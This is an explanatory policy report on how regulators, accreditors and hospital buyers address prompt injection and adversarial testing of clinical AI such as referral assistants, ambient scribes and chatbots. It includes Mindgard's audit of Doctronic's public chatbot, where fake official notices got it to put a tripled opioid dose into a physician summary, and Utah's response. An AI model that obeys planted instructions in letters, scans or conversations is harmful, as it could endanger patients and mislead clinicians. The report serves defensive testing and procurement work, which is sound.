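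Under the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need assessment by a notified body. The referral assistant would therefore probably be high-risk even if a specialist reviewed every ranking. In the United States, the assistant might be exempt from device law with that review.

Taylor Wessing notes that some Class I devices, which their makers self-certify, may fall outside Article 15. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes may not be a device at all, and the same may be true of a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for a medical purpose. In these cases, Article 15 would not apply through device law, however many patients or clinicians used the product.

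The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a chat feature that helps a radiographer find a scanner's menus could drop out of the high-risk category. The change doesn't affect the referral assistant, because the AI is itself the device.

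A separate list in Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care, and a tool on that list could also be a medical device. Under the Omnibus, such a tool goes through the device assessment. It is less clear which start date applies, because the Annex III rules start eight months before those for medical devices. On a literal reading, the earlier date seems to apply.

### How the Act fits with device law

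The MDR requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to specify protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act adds a requirement to address the AI-specific weaknesses it names. Makers must satisfy both laws but can use a single system to do so.

The European Commission announced the joint guidance on this, MDCG 2025-6, on 19 June 2025 (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board (AIB), which bring together national authorities, wrote it as questions and answers for manufacturers. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), its main advice is that manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical file, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale, provided they still cover both sets of requirements.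 High-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR.

For the referral assistant, one risk file could therefore cover both a software crash and a hostile letter. The guidance is not binding. A disclaimer in the document, the AIB's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)*, states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of EU law.

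The Omnibus confirms that the same notified body can assess compliance with Article 15 as part of the device assessment. This is convenient, but it means that reviewers who know medical software must also judge attacks on language models. Existing notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The maker will also depend on whoever supplies its model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, breaching that duty can now lead to a fine. A sensible agreement would cover known weaknesses to prompt injection and notice before the supplier replaces the model.

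### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules for devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed linking a new start date to its decision that standards and other tools were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council of member states both chose fixed dates instead. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change Article 15.

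| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicated requirements it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Article 15, start for medical devices |
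| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

The second date could affect Article 15 directly. The Commission may limit any requirement in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The MDR covers information security only in general terms, whereas Article 15 lists specific AI attacks. Removing that list for devices would therefore be hard to justify, though there is a much stronger case for removing duplicated paperwork.

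Many products will also be exempt, because a system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, so a company that sold one referral assistant in July 2028 could keep selling identical ones without meeting Article 15. For public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the exemption ends with the 2030 deadline.

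Language-model products change often. It is unclear whether a new system prompt or a replacement model is a significant design change, and the Omnibus addresses neither case. From a security point of view, a replacement model should count as one.

### The proposal to take devices out of the Act's main regime

A further change is still under negotiation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, is meant to simplify the device laws. It would also amend the AI Act by moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B.

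The move would make a large difference because only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would instead have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it made detailed rules under the MDR.

When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to write new safety requirements that reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The device proposal's wording, "take into account", is weaker. If the proposal passed without firmer wording, the duty to resist manipulated inputs could depend on rules that did not yet exist.

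The Parliament tried to do the same for devices during the Omnibus negotiations, with industry support. The trade association MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which preferred parallel duties, prevailed, and sees the revision of the MDR and IVDR as the next opportunity. Its members would have to do the extra work, so they have an interest in opposing parallel duties, but duplicated assessments are a real burden.

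The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved the revision, largely keeping the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The Council adopted its own position on 8 December 2026. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed some of that position but warned of fewer independent checks and lower AI safety requirements. Testing companies earn money from such checks, but the warning about AI is consistent with what a move to Section B would do. For now the devices remain in Section A, and makers have to plan for August 2028.

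### United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. In Great Britain, clinical tools that count as devices fall under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate language models. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, to find out where those rules need to change.

In December 2024, the MHRA chose five products for the first round. Two were built on language models. Philips was developing software to draft the summary section of radiology reports, and AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answered clinicians' questions from national guidelines using RAG. The others included Lenus Stratify, which predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease, and a service from Newton's Tree for monitoring AI after it is installed.

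The trials concentrated on detecting and reducing invented content, explaining outputs to users, and noticing when performance declines in use. All three matter for safety, but none is about a deliberate attacker. A RAG product that has stopped inventing guidelines can still repeat a forged one if it is in the source material.

The Airlock's second round, announced in October 2025, included the ambient scribe company Tortus. The Airlock would be a good place to test a product against hostile referral letters or altered guidelines, since the regulator and the maker examine it together. Taking part does not amount to approval. The findings do not bind other makers and are useful mainly as evidence for future MHRA guidance.

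NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, issued in April 2025, has more immediate effects. It distinguishes tools that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise it. Summarising counts as "high functionality", which probably makes the product a medical device and means the maker needs at least Class I status for it. This is stricter than the American approach to scribes.

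Class I status does not guarantee an independent security check, however, because the maker of an ordinary Class I device declares it compliant and registers it with the MHRA. The NHS therefore relies on other safeguards. The guidance refers to two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software, and to the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a checklist for NHS buyers. The guidance is advisory, but the two standards are mandatory in the English NHS.

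The security test comes from the DTAC. The version in use when NHS England issued the guidance called for an "external penetration test" covering the OWASP Top 10 within the previous 12 months. The Top 10 is OWASP's older list of web application weaknesses, separate from its list for language models. A scribe could pass such a test even if no one had tried to plant a false allergy in the note from inside the consulting room.

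In June 2025 NHS England warned that staff were widely using AI scribes that did not meet its requirements. Even a perfect security test in the guidance would not have helped with those products.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. It calls for security testing before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The code is voluntary and covers every industry. NHS England could make it much more useful by asking makers of AI scribes to show that they followed it.

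### Australia

In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software as a medical device under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment.

In Australia, an AI scribe that turns a recorded consultation into a note, without analysing or interpreting it, is generally not a medical device. It becomes one if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not state. The manufacturer must then enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before supplying it, unless an exemption applies. By the same test, a general chatbot with no medical purpose is not a medical device, but a company that builds a language model into a product for diagnosing patients has a manufacturer's duties, even if another company supplies the model.

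This boundary is easy to cross by accident, because an update that adds suggested diagnoses can turn an office tool into an unregistered medical device. In July 2025, after reviewing how it regulates medical software and AI, the TGA reported that some scribes already had such functions and might be on the market unlawfully. It said it would pursue this as a compliance matter. Its concern was whether the products were registered and assessed, rather than whether someone could manipulate them.

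Software that qualifies as a device must meet the Essential Principles, which are binding safety and performance requirements. The principles for software cover cybersecurity, including protection, where appropriate, against unauthorised access, influence or manipulation. A planted instruction that changes a referral fits the ordinary sense of "manipulation", but the principles do not name prompt injection or specify how to test for it. The TGA also publishes cybersecurity guidance for device makers, which helps interpret the principles but does not have the same force.

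Australia exempts some decision support software for health professionals from registration, under conditions similar to the American ones, but the software must still meet the Essential Principles. An Australian maker of an exempt guideline search tool is therefore still legally required to secure it, even though no regulator checks the tool before sale.

### Canada

Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, published in February 2025, explains what makers should send with licence applications for devices in Classes II, III and IV, the classes that need a licence. Like the FDA, Health Canada excludes some software that only supports a professional's judgement, so the guidance does not cover all clinical software.

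The guidance covers a device from design to use. Makers should describe their risk management, show how they chose their data, test the model on data not used for training, and explain how they will monitor the device after sale. They should also check whether performance differs between patient groups. These expectations concern robustness to ordinary changes, such as a new hospital or a different population, rather than resistance to attack.

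Health Canada expects manufacturers to apply good machine learning practice, a set of ten principles it issued with the FDA and the MHRA in 2021. One principle calls for "robust cybersecurity practices", and another mentions security risks alongside problems such as overfitting, but neither describes an attack. Health Canada's separate 2019 guidance on device cybersecurity is more practical and covers penetration testing and malformed inputs. Tests based on its malformed-input advice, like the fuzz testing the FDA advises, would probably miss prompt injection.

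Neither guidance document is law, but the Medical Devices Regulations are. They require software to be "designed to perform as intended by the manufacturer" and its performance to be validated. Health Canada can ask for more information before it grants a licence, so a reviewer worried about prompt injection could ask for test results. A manufacturer may also agree on a change control plan in advance, as in the United States.

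### The four compared

| | Operative words | Binding? | Hostile inputs | Prompt injection | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, Article 15 | Resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter outputs | Yes, for high-risk devices from 2 August 2028 | Named, along with data poisoning | Not named, but fits the wording | Not named in Article 15 |
| **UK:** NHS England scribe guidance | Summarising is "high functionality" | No, but it relies on mandatory safety standards | Covered by general security checks | Named in a separate voluntary code | "External penetration test" through the DTAC |
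| **Australia:** Essential Principles | Protect against unauthorised access, influence or manipulation | Yes, for devices | Covered in general terms | Not named | Not named |
| **Canada:** 2025 machine-learning guidance | Apply "robust cybersecurity practices", through the joint principles | No, but the device regulations are | Covered in general terms | Not named | Penetration testing in separate guidance |

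## What accreditors, industry coalitions and hospital buyers ask for

A hospital can refuse to buy an ambient scribe until the maker tests it for prompt injection, even if no device regulator has reviewed the product. Accreditors and industry coalitions influence that decision by describing good practice, and a contract can make their advice binding. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) does not mention hostile inputs. In 2026 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition that advises the US government on threats to health care, published much more specific advice, which includes testing for prompt injection.

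### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) announced a partnership in June 2025 that the Joint Commission (2025) said would promote good AI practice in over 80% of US health care organisations and programmes. CHAI (2025) announced the first result, guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, on 17 September. It covers AI used in care, clinical documentation, scheduling, patient communication and administration, so it applies to AI scribes and many chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. Fenwick lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

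The guidance has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. To protect patient data from theft and misuse, the security part recommends encryption, access controls, regular security assessments, vulnerability scans and an incident response plan. Hospitals should also reserve the right to audit vendors' compliance with data use agreements. These measures are sensible but would not stop a referral letter with a planted instruction, because it arrives by the normal route from someone entitled to send it.

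The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to ask how the vendor tested a tool and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents their own patients. They also say hospitals should keep checking performance after installation, more often for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and vendors should tell hospitals about model changes that might call for an extra check. These checks could catch a tool that works badly on older patients or gets worse after an update. But a tool that fails only when someone tries to mislead it could pass them all, because the guidance does not suggest testing for this.

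The two organisations promised playbooks with more practical detail and a certification based on them. More than 150 people contributed to CHAI's governance playbooks, which HIT Consultant describes as an auditable framework meant to suit community clinics as well as large academic hospitals. The Joint Commission has since launched the voluntary certification, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It is open to hospitals and health systems and covers five areas:

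- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

None of these headings mentions hostile inputs, although the detailed standards under the fourth could include them. The certification assesses how an organisation manages AI and does not validate individual products. A certified hospital may therefore oversee its chatbot well, but the certificate is not evidence that the chatbot resists manipulation.

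### CHAI's cybersecurity work group

In August 2026 CHAI announced a work group of nearly 100 people from health systems, insurers and industry. The group planned to meet every two weeks and publish guidance by the end of the year, including a risk assessment tool and playbooks on defensive and offensive security (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September it was still developing the playbooks (Digital Health Insights, *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks*, 2026).

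CHAI warns about attackers who use powerful AI models against hospitals. It says these models cut the time an attack takes from days to minutes and make it easier to steal patient records and run ransomware operations on a large scale. In prompt injection, the attacker instead manipulates the hospital's own AI. The two can overlap, since an attacker could use one model to write injections for another, but a playbook for defending against faster ransomware attacks might not protect an AI scribe that follows instructions it hears in the room.

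### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's two guides

The council's cybersecurity group includes hospitals, insurers, device makers and health technology companies. Its advice is voluntary. The American Hospital Association (2026) has recommended the second of the group's two guides to hospitals, vendors and suppliers. One co-leader of both guides works for Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals and so has an interest in thorough vendor checks. Even so, the advice on testing is consistent with the experimental evidence.

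The first is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026). It covers products bought from outside companies, including chatbots and ambient scribes, which it labels as not regulated by the FDA. It excludes tools that hospitals build themselves and tools that individual staff use only for their own productivity. Purchasing rules also do little about AI that staff adopt without the IT department's approval, which seems common, judging by the survey for Imprivata that Bettelheim reports.

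Before a product goes live, the council recommends that the hospital write a threat model for each place where the product connects to clinical work. For a scribe, this includes injection through spoken commands. The hospital should then:

1. attack the product using the prompt-injection routes in the threat model
2. test the filters on its inputs and outputs
3. check that any agent has only the permissions it needs
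4. confirm that other clinical systems treat the model's output as untrusted
5. confirm that the product separates system instructions from user input

Models do not reliably respect that separation, so the last check could give false reassurance, and the result of the first test matters more. The council also bases part of the threat model on OWASP's 2025 list of risks and tells hospitals to check for a newer version. The newer version now available ranks excessive agency third, up from sixth.

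The second guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (May 2026), adds a recommendation on red-teaming, which the council treats as separate from an ordinary network penetration test. Testers should attempt prompt injection and jailbreaks, and try to extract patient data or make the model produce harmful clinical recommendations or reach systems it should not. They should do so before the product goes live, after each material model update and at least once a year. The council considers indirect injection a particular danger in health care because hospitals routinely take in faxes, outside records and patients' messages that they do not control.

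The red-teaming recommendation applies only to tools that the hospital rates as high or critical risk. In the April guide, the council's example of high risk is AI-driven triage, and its example of medium risk is decision support where a clinician makes the final decision. The recommendation would therefore cover the hypothetical referral assistant if its rankings went straight to the booking software, but not if a specialist reviewed them. The version with specialist review may also fall outside FDA oversight.

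A scribe's rating depends on which part of the May guide the hospital uses. One template gives 0 to 3 points each for patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and the risk of bias, and a total of 9 or more means high risk. A scribe that only drafts notes might score 2 for data sensitivity and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 6, or medium risk. But the guide's model policy rates a tool as high risk if it influences clinical work and handles significant amounts of patient data, and most scribes do both. Neither method measures how easily an outsider can put text into the tool. Hospitals can avoid the problem by following the April guide, which doesn't limit prompt-injection tests to high-risk products.

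Neither guide sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attacks.

### What to ask a vendor

Question 21 in the AI-specific section of the April guide's long vendor questionnaire asks vendors to explain how they mitigate prompt injection and adversarial attacks and how they test robustness. A vendor could truthfully answer that it filters inputs and runs adversarial tests before each release, which would tell the hospital almost nothing about how the product performed. More specific requests are harder to answer with a general assurance.

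The middle column of this table lists the Health Sector Coordinating Council's recommendations from its two guides. The right-hand column lists inferences from the research on testing, and no body described here has published these inferences as requirements.

| Request | Published recommendation | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The hospital writes one, and the vendor supplies its risk assessments | The vendor supplies its own threat model, stating who it assumed could write to each input |
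| Version tested | The vendor supplies a version history and names the underlying model | The test report also gives the versions of the system prompt, filters and document store |
| Attack results | The vendor supplies security test results, including adversarial robustness, and testers rate each finding by risk | The report gives the number of attempts, the definition of success, the results at each level of severity and the false refusal rate |
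| Retesting | Red-teaming follows each material model update for high-risk tools | A new system prompt or filter also triggers a retest |
| Independent testing | The hospital may audit the vendor's security controls and hire outside auditors | The contract expressly allows simulated attacks on a test copy of the product |

The audit clause in the council's sample contract lets the hospital inspect the vendor's facilities, systems and security controls with 30 days' notice, but it does not mention testing the product by attacking it. Another sample clause forbids the customer to reverse engineer the model or try to extract it. A vendor could argue that some red-team tests break that rule, so the contract needs an explicit exception for them.

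The April sample clause on updates requires the vendor to describe model changes at least 30 days before making them, and the hospital may delay or reject an update that fails its tests. The May guide's shorter clause covers changes to the AI supply chain, such as a new underlying model, and requires notice "within 30 days of" the change. A vendor could read that as permission to replace the model and tell the hospital a month later. The April wording is better for security because the hospital can test the new model before patients encounter it.

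An update can weaken a product even if it doesn't change the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates often return settings to the vendor's defaults, and recommends checking the settings after each update. If an update switched off a filter, the results of the vendor's earlier attack tests would no longer describe the product in use.

### Can small hospitals do this?

Many hospitals lack the staff and money to run adversarial tests on their own software. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, a health system executive says thin or negative margins make advanced security tools hard to afford. Bettelheim says rural hospitals may need AI the most and could be especially vulnerable. If every hospital had to run its own red team, small ones would probably ignore the rule or go without useful tools.

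The Health Sector Coordinating Council accepts this and suggests that hospitals rely mainly on the vendor's red-team evidence and add a few tests of prompt injection and of their own connections to the product. This division of work is reasonable because the vendor knows how its defences operate and can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, while only the hospital knows which faxes and records its copy of the product will read. But the vendor chooses the attacks and wants to sell the product, so a report from independent testers is worth more than the vendor's own summary.

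The council's shortest questionnaire undermines its advice because it omits prompt injection. Its 15 essential questions, meant for all hospitals, include one about penetration tests, but the question about prompt injection appears only in the next set, for tools of medium risk or higher. A separate list of minimum controls assigns the essential set to small hospitals and the longer set to medium-sized ones. A small hospital that followed the list could therefore buy a high-risk tool without asking about prompt injection, even though adding the question would be free.

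Shared testing could reduce the cost further, since many hospitals buy the same products. Suppose 20 hospitals can each try 15 attacks on the same version of a scribe. If all 15 fail at one hospital, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. If the hospitals split 300 different attacks among themselves and all of them fail, the upper bound falls to about 1%, provided the attacks are independent. Each hospital would still have to test its own connections.

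The council encourages hospitals to share strategies and to ask a vendor's existing customers about its products. But the council's sample confidentiality clause covers security assessments and performance benchmarks, and allows disclosure only to employees and contractors who need the information. Hospitals that want to share results with each other would need the vendor's permission, preferably in the original contract.

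An outside laboratory could test a product once and give the results to every buyer. CHAI planned a network of assurance laboratories to evaluate health AI but has abandoned the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Commercial security firms can still do this testing. If the vendor pays, small hospitals avoid the cost, but the vendor may be able to choose a lenient firm or publish only the favourable findings. Buyers could reduce that risk by asking for the full report, including the scope the vendor set, and by agreeing on which firms they will accept.

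## The Doctronic disclosure and Utah's requirements before and after it

Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers health advice through a public chatbot and uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. In March 2026 Mindgard, a London security company, reported that it had manipulated the chatbot into giving dangerous advice and putting a false opioid dose in a summary for a physician. Mindgard did not test the Utah renewal service, which has limits that the chatbot lacks. Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not require anyone to test the renewal service with hostile inputs, but the state now asks applicants for a version of their product that it can attack.

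### What Utah agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that relaxes some rules for a limited, supervised trial. The legislature created the office in May 2024 and lets it change how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Deseret News (2026) reported the state's announcement on 6 January 2026.

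The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, for up to 12 more. During that time, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions with AI. Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law still applies. However, the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). The security duties in section 524B apply only when a company submits an application to the FDA, so the state's agreement was probably the main outside check on the service's security.

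A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. The AI reads the name, drug and dose, and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. The software queries Surescripts, which supplies records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed provider takes over.
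4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The AI may renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list of 192, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

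Physicians review fewer renewals as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, but some accounts describe more review. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 250 renewals for each drug class, which would mean 2,250 renewals across the nine classes on the drug list.

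The terms matter outside Utah too. Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes and Wyoming is preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

### What the agreement measured

In phase one, Doctronic must report what share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often a renewal reaches the pharmacy's computer system. In phase two, it must also report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and in phase three, customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement does not set a minimum for any of these measures.

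It also does not require a test in which someone tries to mislead the AI. The cybersecurity clause mainly concerns data leaks. Doctronic must keep test systems separate from live ones, maintain enough server capacity, manage its equipment and check that nobody has altered its software. It must also update its security to deal with emerging threats. That duty is broad enough to cover prompt injection, but the company could meet the clause's specific requirements without trying such an attack.

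Under Doctronic's safety plan, which is part of the agreement, a second language model reviews every patient conversation, and other software checks for dangerous drug interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. The second model might detect a crude attack, but a checking model gave little protection in the experiments by Clusmann and colleagues, so Doctronic's would need its own attack tests.

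The plan also cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors include Doctronic's two chief executives. Doctronic's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The 99.2% figure became part of the public case for the pilot, but it comes from urgent care rather than prescription renewals and does not measure resistance to attack.

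Doctronic may have run attack tests that the agreement did not require. Matt Pavelle, one of its chief executives, said the company carries out "ongoing adversarial testing", according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. But the agreement did not require the company to give the state any results.

### What Mindgard found

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes an audit of the public chatbot that began on 9 January, three days after Utah's announcement. The testers used direct injection to get the chatbot to accept fake official notices as genuine. In one test, a fake notice raised the standard dose of an opioid. The chatbot then recommended the higher dose in the summary that Doctronic's software prepares for a physician before a video consultation.

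The summary is the most worrying part because it makes a false dose look like the software's own assessment, whereas a physician who hears a patient ask for an unusually high dose has an obvious reason to be suspicious. Mindgard did not request any prescriptions or involve a practising physician, so its test cannot show how often a doctor would have caught the error. A careful doctor should notice the false dose, which was three times the usual one, but a smaller change to a less notorious drug would be easier to miss.

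Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, so it benefits from publicity about them. Its chief product officer told Axios that such targets were among the easiest he had broken. That ranking is one vendor's opinion, but the underlying result is plausible because forged medical evidence also misled flagship models in the *JAMA Network Open* study.

Mindgard gives this timeline for its report to Doctronic:

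| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Mindgard asks how to report the flaws, then sends its findings to a support employee, who forwards them to an internal team |
| 25 January | An automated message closes the support ticket |
| 27 January | Mindgard replies that the problem remains and that it intends to publish |
| 29 January | A second automated message closes the ticket again |
| 3 March | Mindgard publishes, 39 days after its first report |

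The automated messages show that a report about false medical advice went through the same support queue as ordinary customer complaints, but they don't show whether anyone at Doctronic worked on the problem. The company's agreement with Utah required it to report user complaints and harmful outcomes to the state, but had no specific rule for findings from security researchers.

### Doctronic's reply

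Doctronic gave its fullest answer in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. Pavelle said Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in Utah, and that unsafe text from a chatbot cannot authorise a prescription. He said the Utah system reads the patient's medications from their records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases and refers anomalies to a physician. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, described an additional AI layer that monitors conversations and can intervene.

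The agreement supports much of this. Opioids are not on the drug list, and the service is not allowed to change doses. Even if someone got the Utah model to state that a triple dose of an opioid was standard, the service should not be able to send that prescription to a pharmacy. Headlines suggesting that Mindgard had tricked a prescribing bot therefore went beyond Mindgard's evidence.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, responded that his company could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed. Utah's AI office made the same distinction as Doctronic, telling MedCity News that the findings did not reflect the system in the pilot. A separate system could still share the weakness, and to find out, someone would have to attack a test copy of the renewal service.

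The agreement helps to identify what such a test should cover, because some information reaches the service from the patient and some from elsewhere:

| Information | Who supplies it | Main check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the label | Patient | Comparison with the patient's identity and pharmacy records | The image could be forged or contain text meant for the model |
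| Prescription history | Pharmacies, through Surescripts | The source is outside the patient's direct control | A drug may look current after a doctor has stopped it |
| Symptoms, side effects and recent illness | Patient | The AI's questions, and physician review in phase one | The patient may lie, or the model may skip a question or fail to refer the case |

The photograph is the obvious place to start, since it could contain written instructions, as the scans in the oncology experiments did. Checking the pharmacy record should prevent a patient from inventing a drug or raising a dose, if the software stops when it finds no match. The agreement covers only cases where Surescripts has a newer, different prescription, but MedCity News reports that the service confirms an earlier prescription before allowing a refill.

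Pavelle's phrase "medical records" makes the check sound broader than it is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, distinguishes sharply between a full health record and the Surescripts record, which mainly lists what pharmacies have dispensed. The AI depends heavily on the patient's answers when it lacks the full record, which may show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug.

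The more realistic danger in Utah is therefore an improper renewal of a drug the patient has taken before. Pavelle told MedCity News that he doubted there was much of a black market for statins, and he is probably right, but a patient might just want to avoid an appointment. The original list also included flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Continuing any of these drugs without a proper check can be dangerous.

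A patient can lie to a human doctor for the same reason. Prompt injection could also make the model stop asking the right questions or ignore an answer that should have sent the case to a physician. Ordinary software can enforce the drug list and the ban on changing doses relatively easily, and Pavelle said the chatbot cannot alter that code. The decision to refer a complex case depends more on the AI's judgement, so it deserves more attack testing than the ban on opioids.

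### Utah's response and the calls for suspension

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and that independent red-teaming was valuable. About three months after launch, the office published a status update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in phase one, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed disagreements between the AI and the supervising clinicians and rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate".

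The update also mentions a third-party red-teaming report that found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". This is probably Mindgard's report, though the update does not name the company. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm "to typical users" and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

The agreement supports the conclusion about controlled substances well. The conclusion about typical users does not address Mindgard's attacks, because typical users do not try to manipulate the tool. The most useful response would have been to repeat Mindgard's attacks on the renewal service, but the office does not report whether it or Doctronic did so. The lack of serious incidents is mildly reassuring, but the office had received only two monthly reports, and a clinician had to authorise every prescription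 during that time.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The letter did not mention prompt injection or Mindgard.

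The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also invited the board to examine how often physicians agreed with the AI and how often cases went to a physician.

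Physician review was a good reason not to suspend phase one, since a physician could stop a bad renewal before the patient received the drug. It is a weaker reason to allow the later phases, when physicians see a renewal only afterwards or not at all. The state said Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, but the data it offered the board would not show whether the service could withstand an attack without that prior review.

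In its May memorandum, the AI office considered whether to require access to a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. It recommended encouraging patients to share the record or book a free telehealth appointment, but not requiring either. The office argued that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, and that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions with limited information. It acknowledged that these comparisons were imperfect, because the pilot focuses on chronic disease, where changes over time matter most.

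The office also proposed removing flecainide from the list and adding checks for other drugs. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding and recent procedures before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results and regular physician visits. The office wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying that the company could not be liable for malpractice.

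These are sensible clinical changes, and the required visits and laboratory results would also limit what someone could achieve by manipulating the conversation. The bleeding questions offer less protection against attack, because the patient supplies the answers and the AI has to act on them. The memorandum contains no proposal to test the service with hostile inputs.

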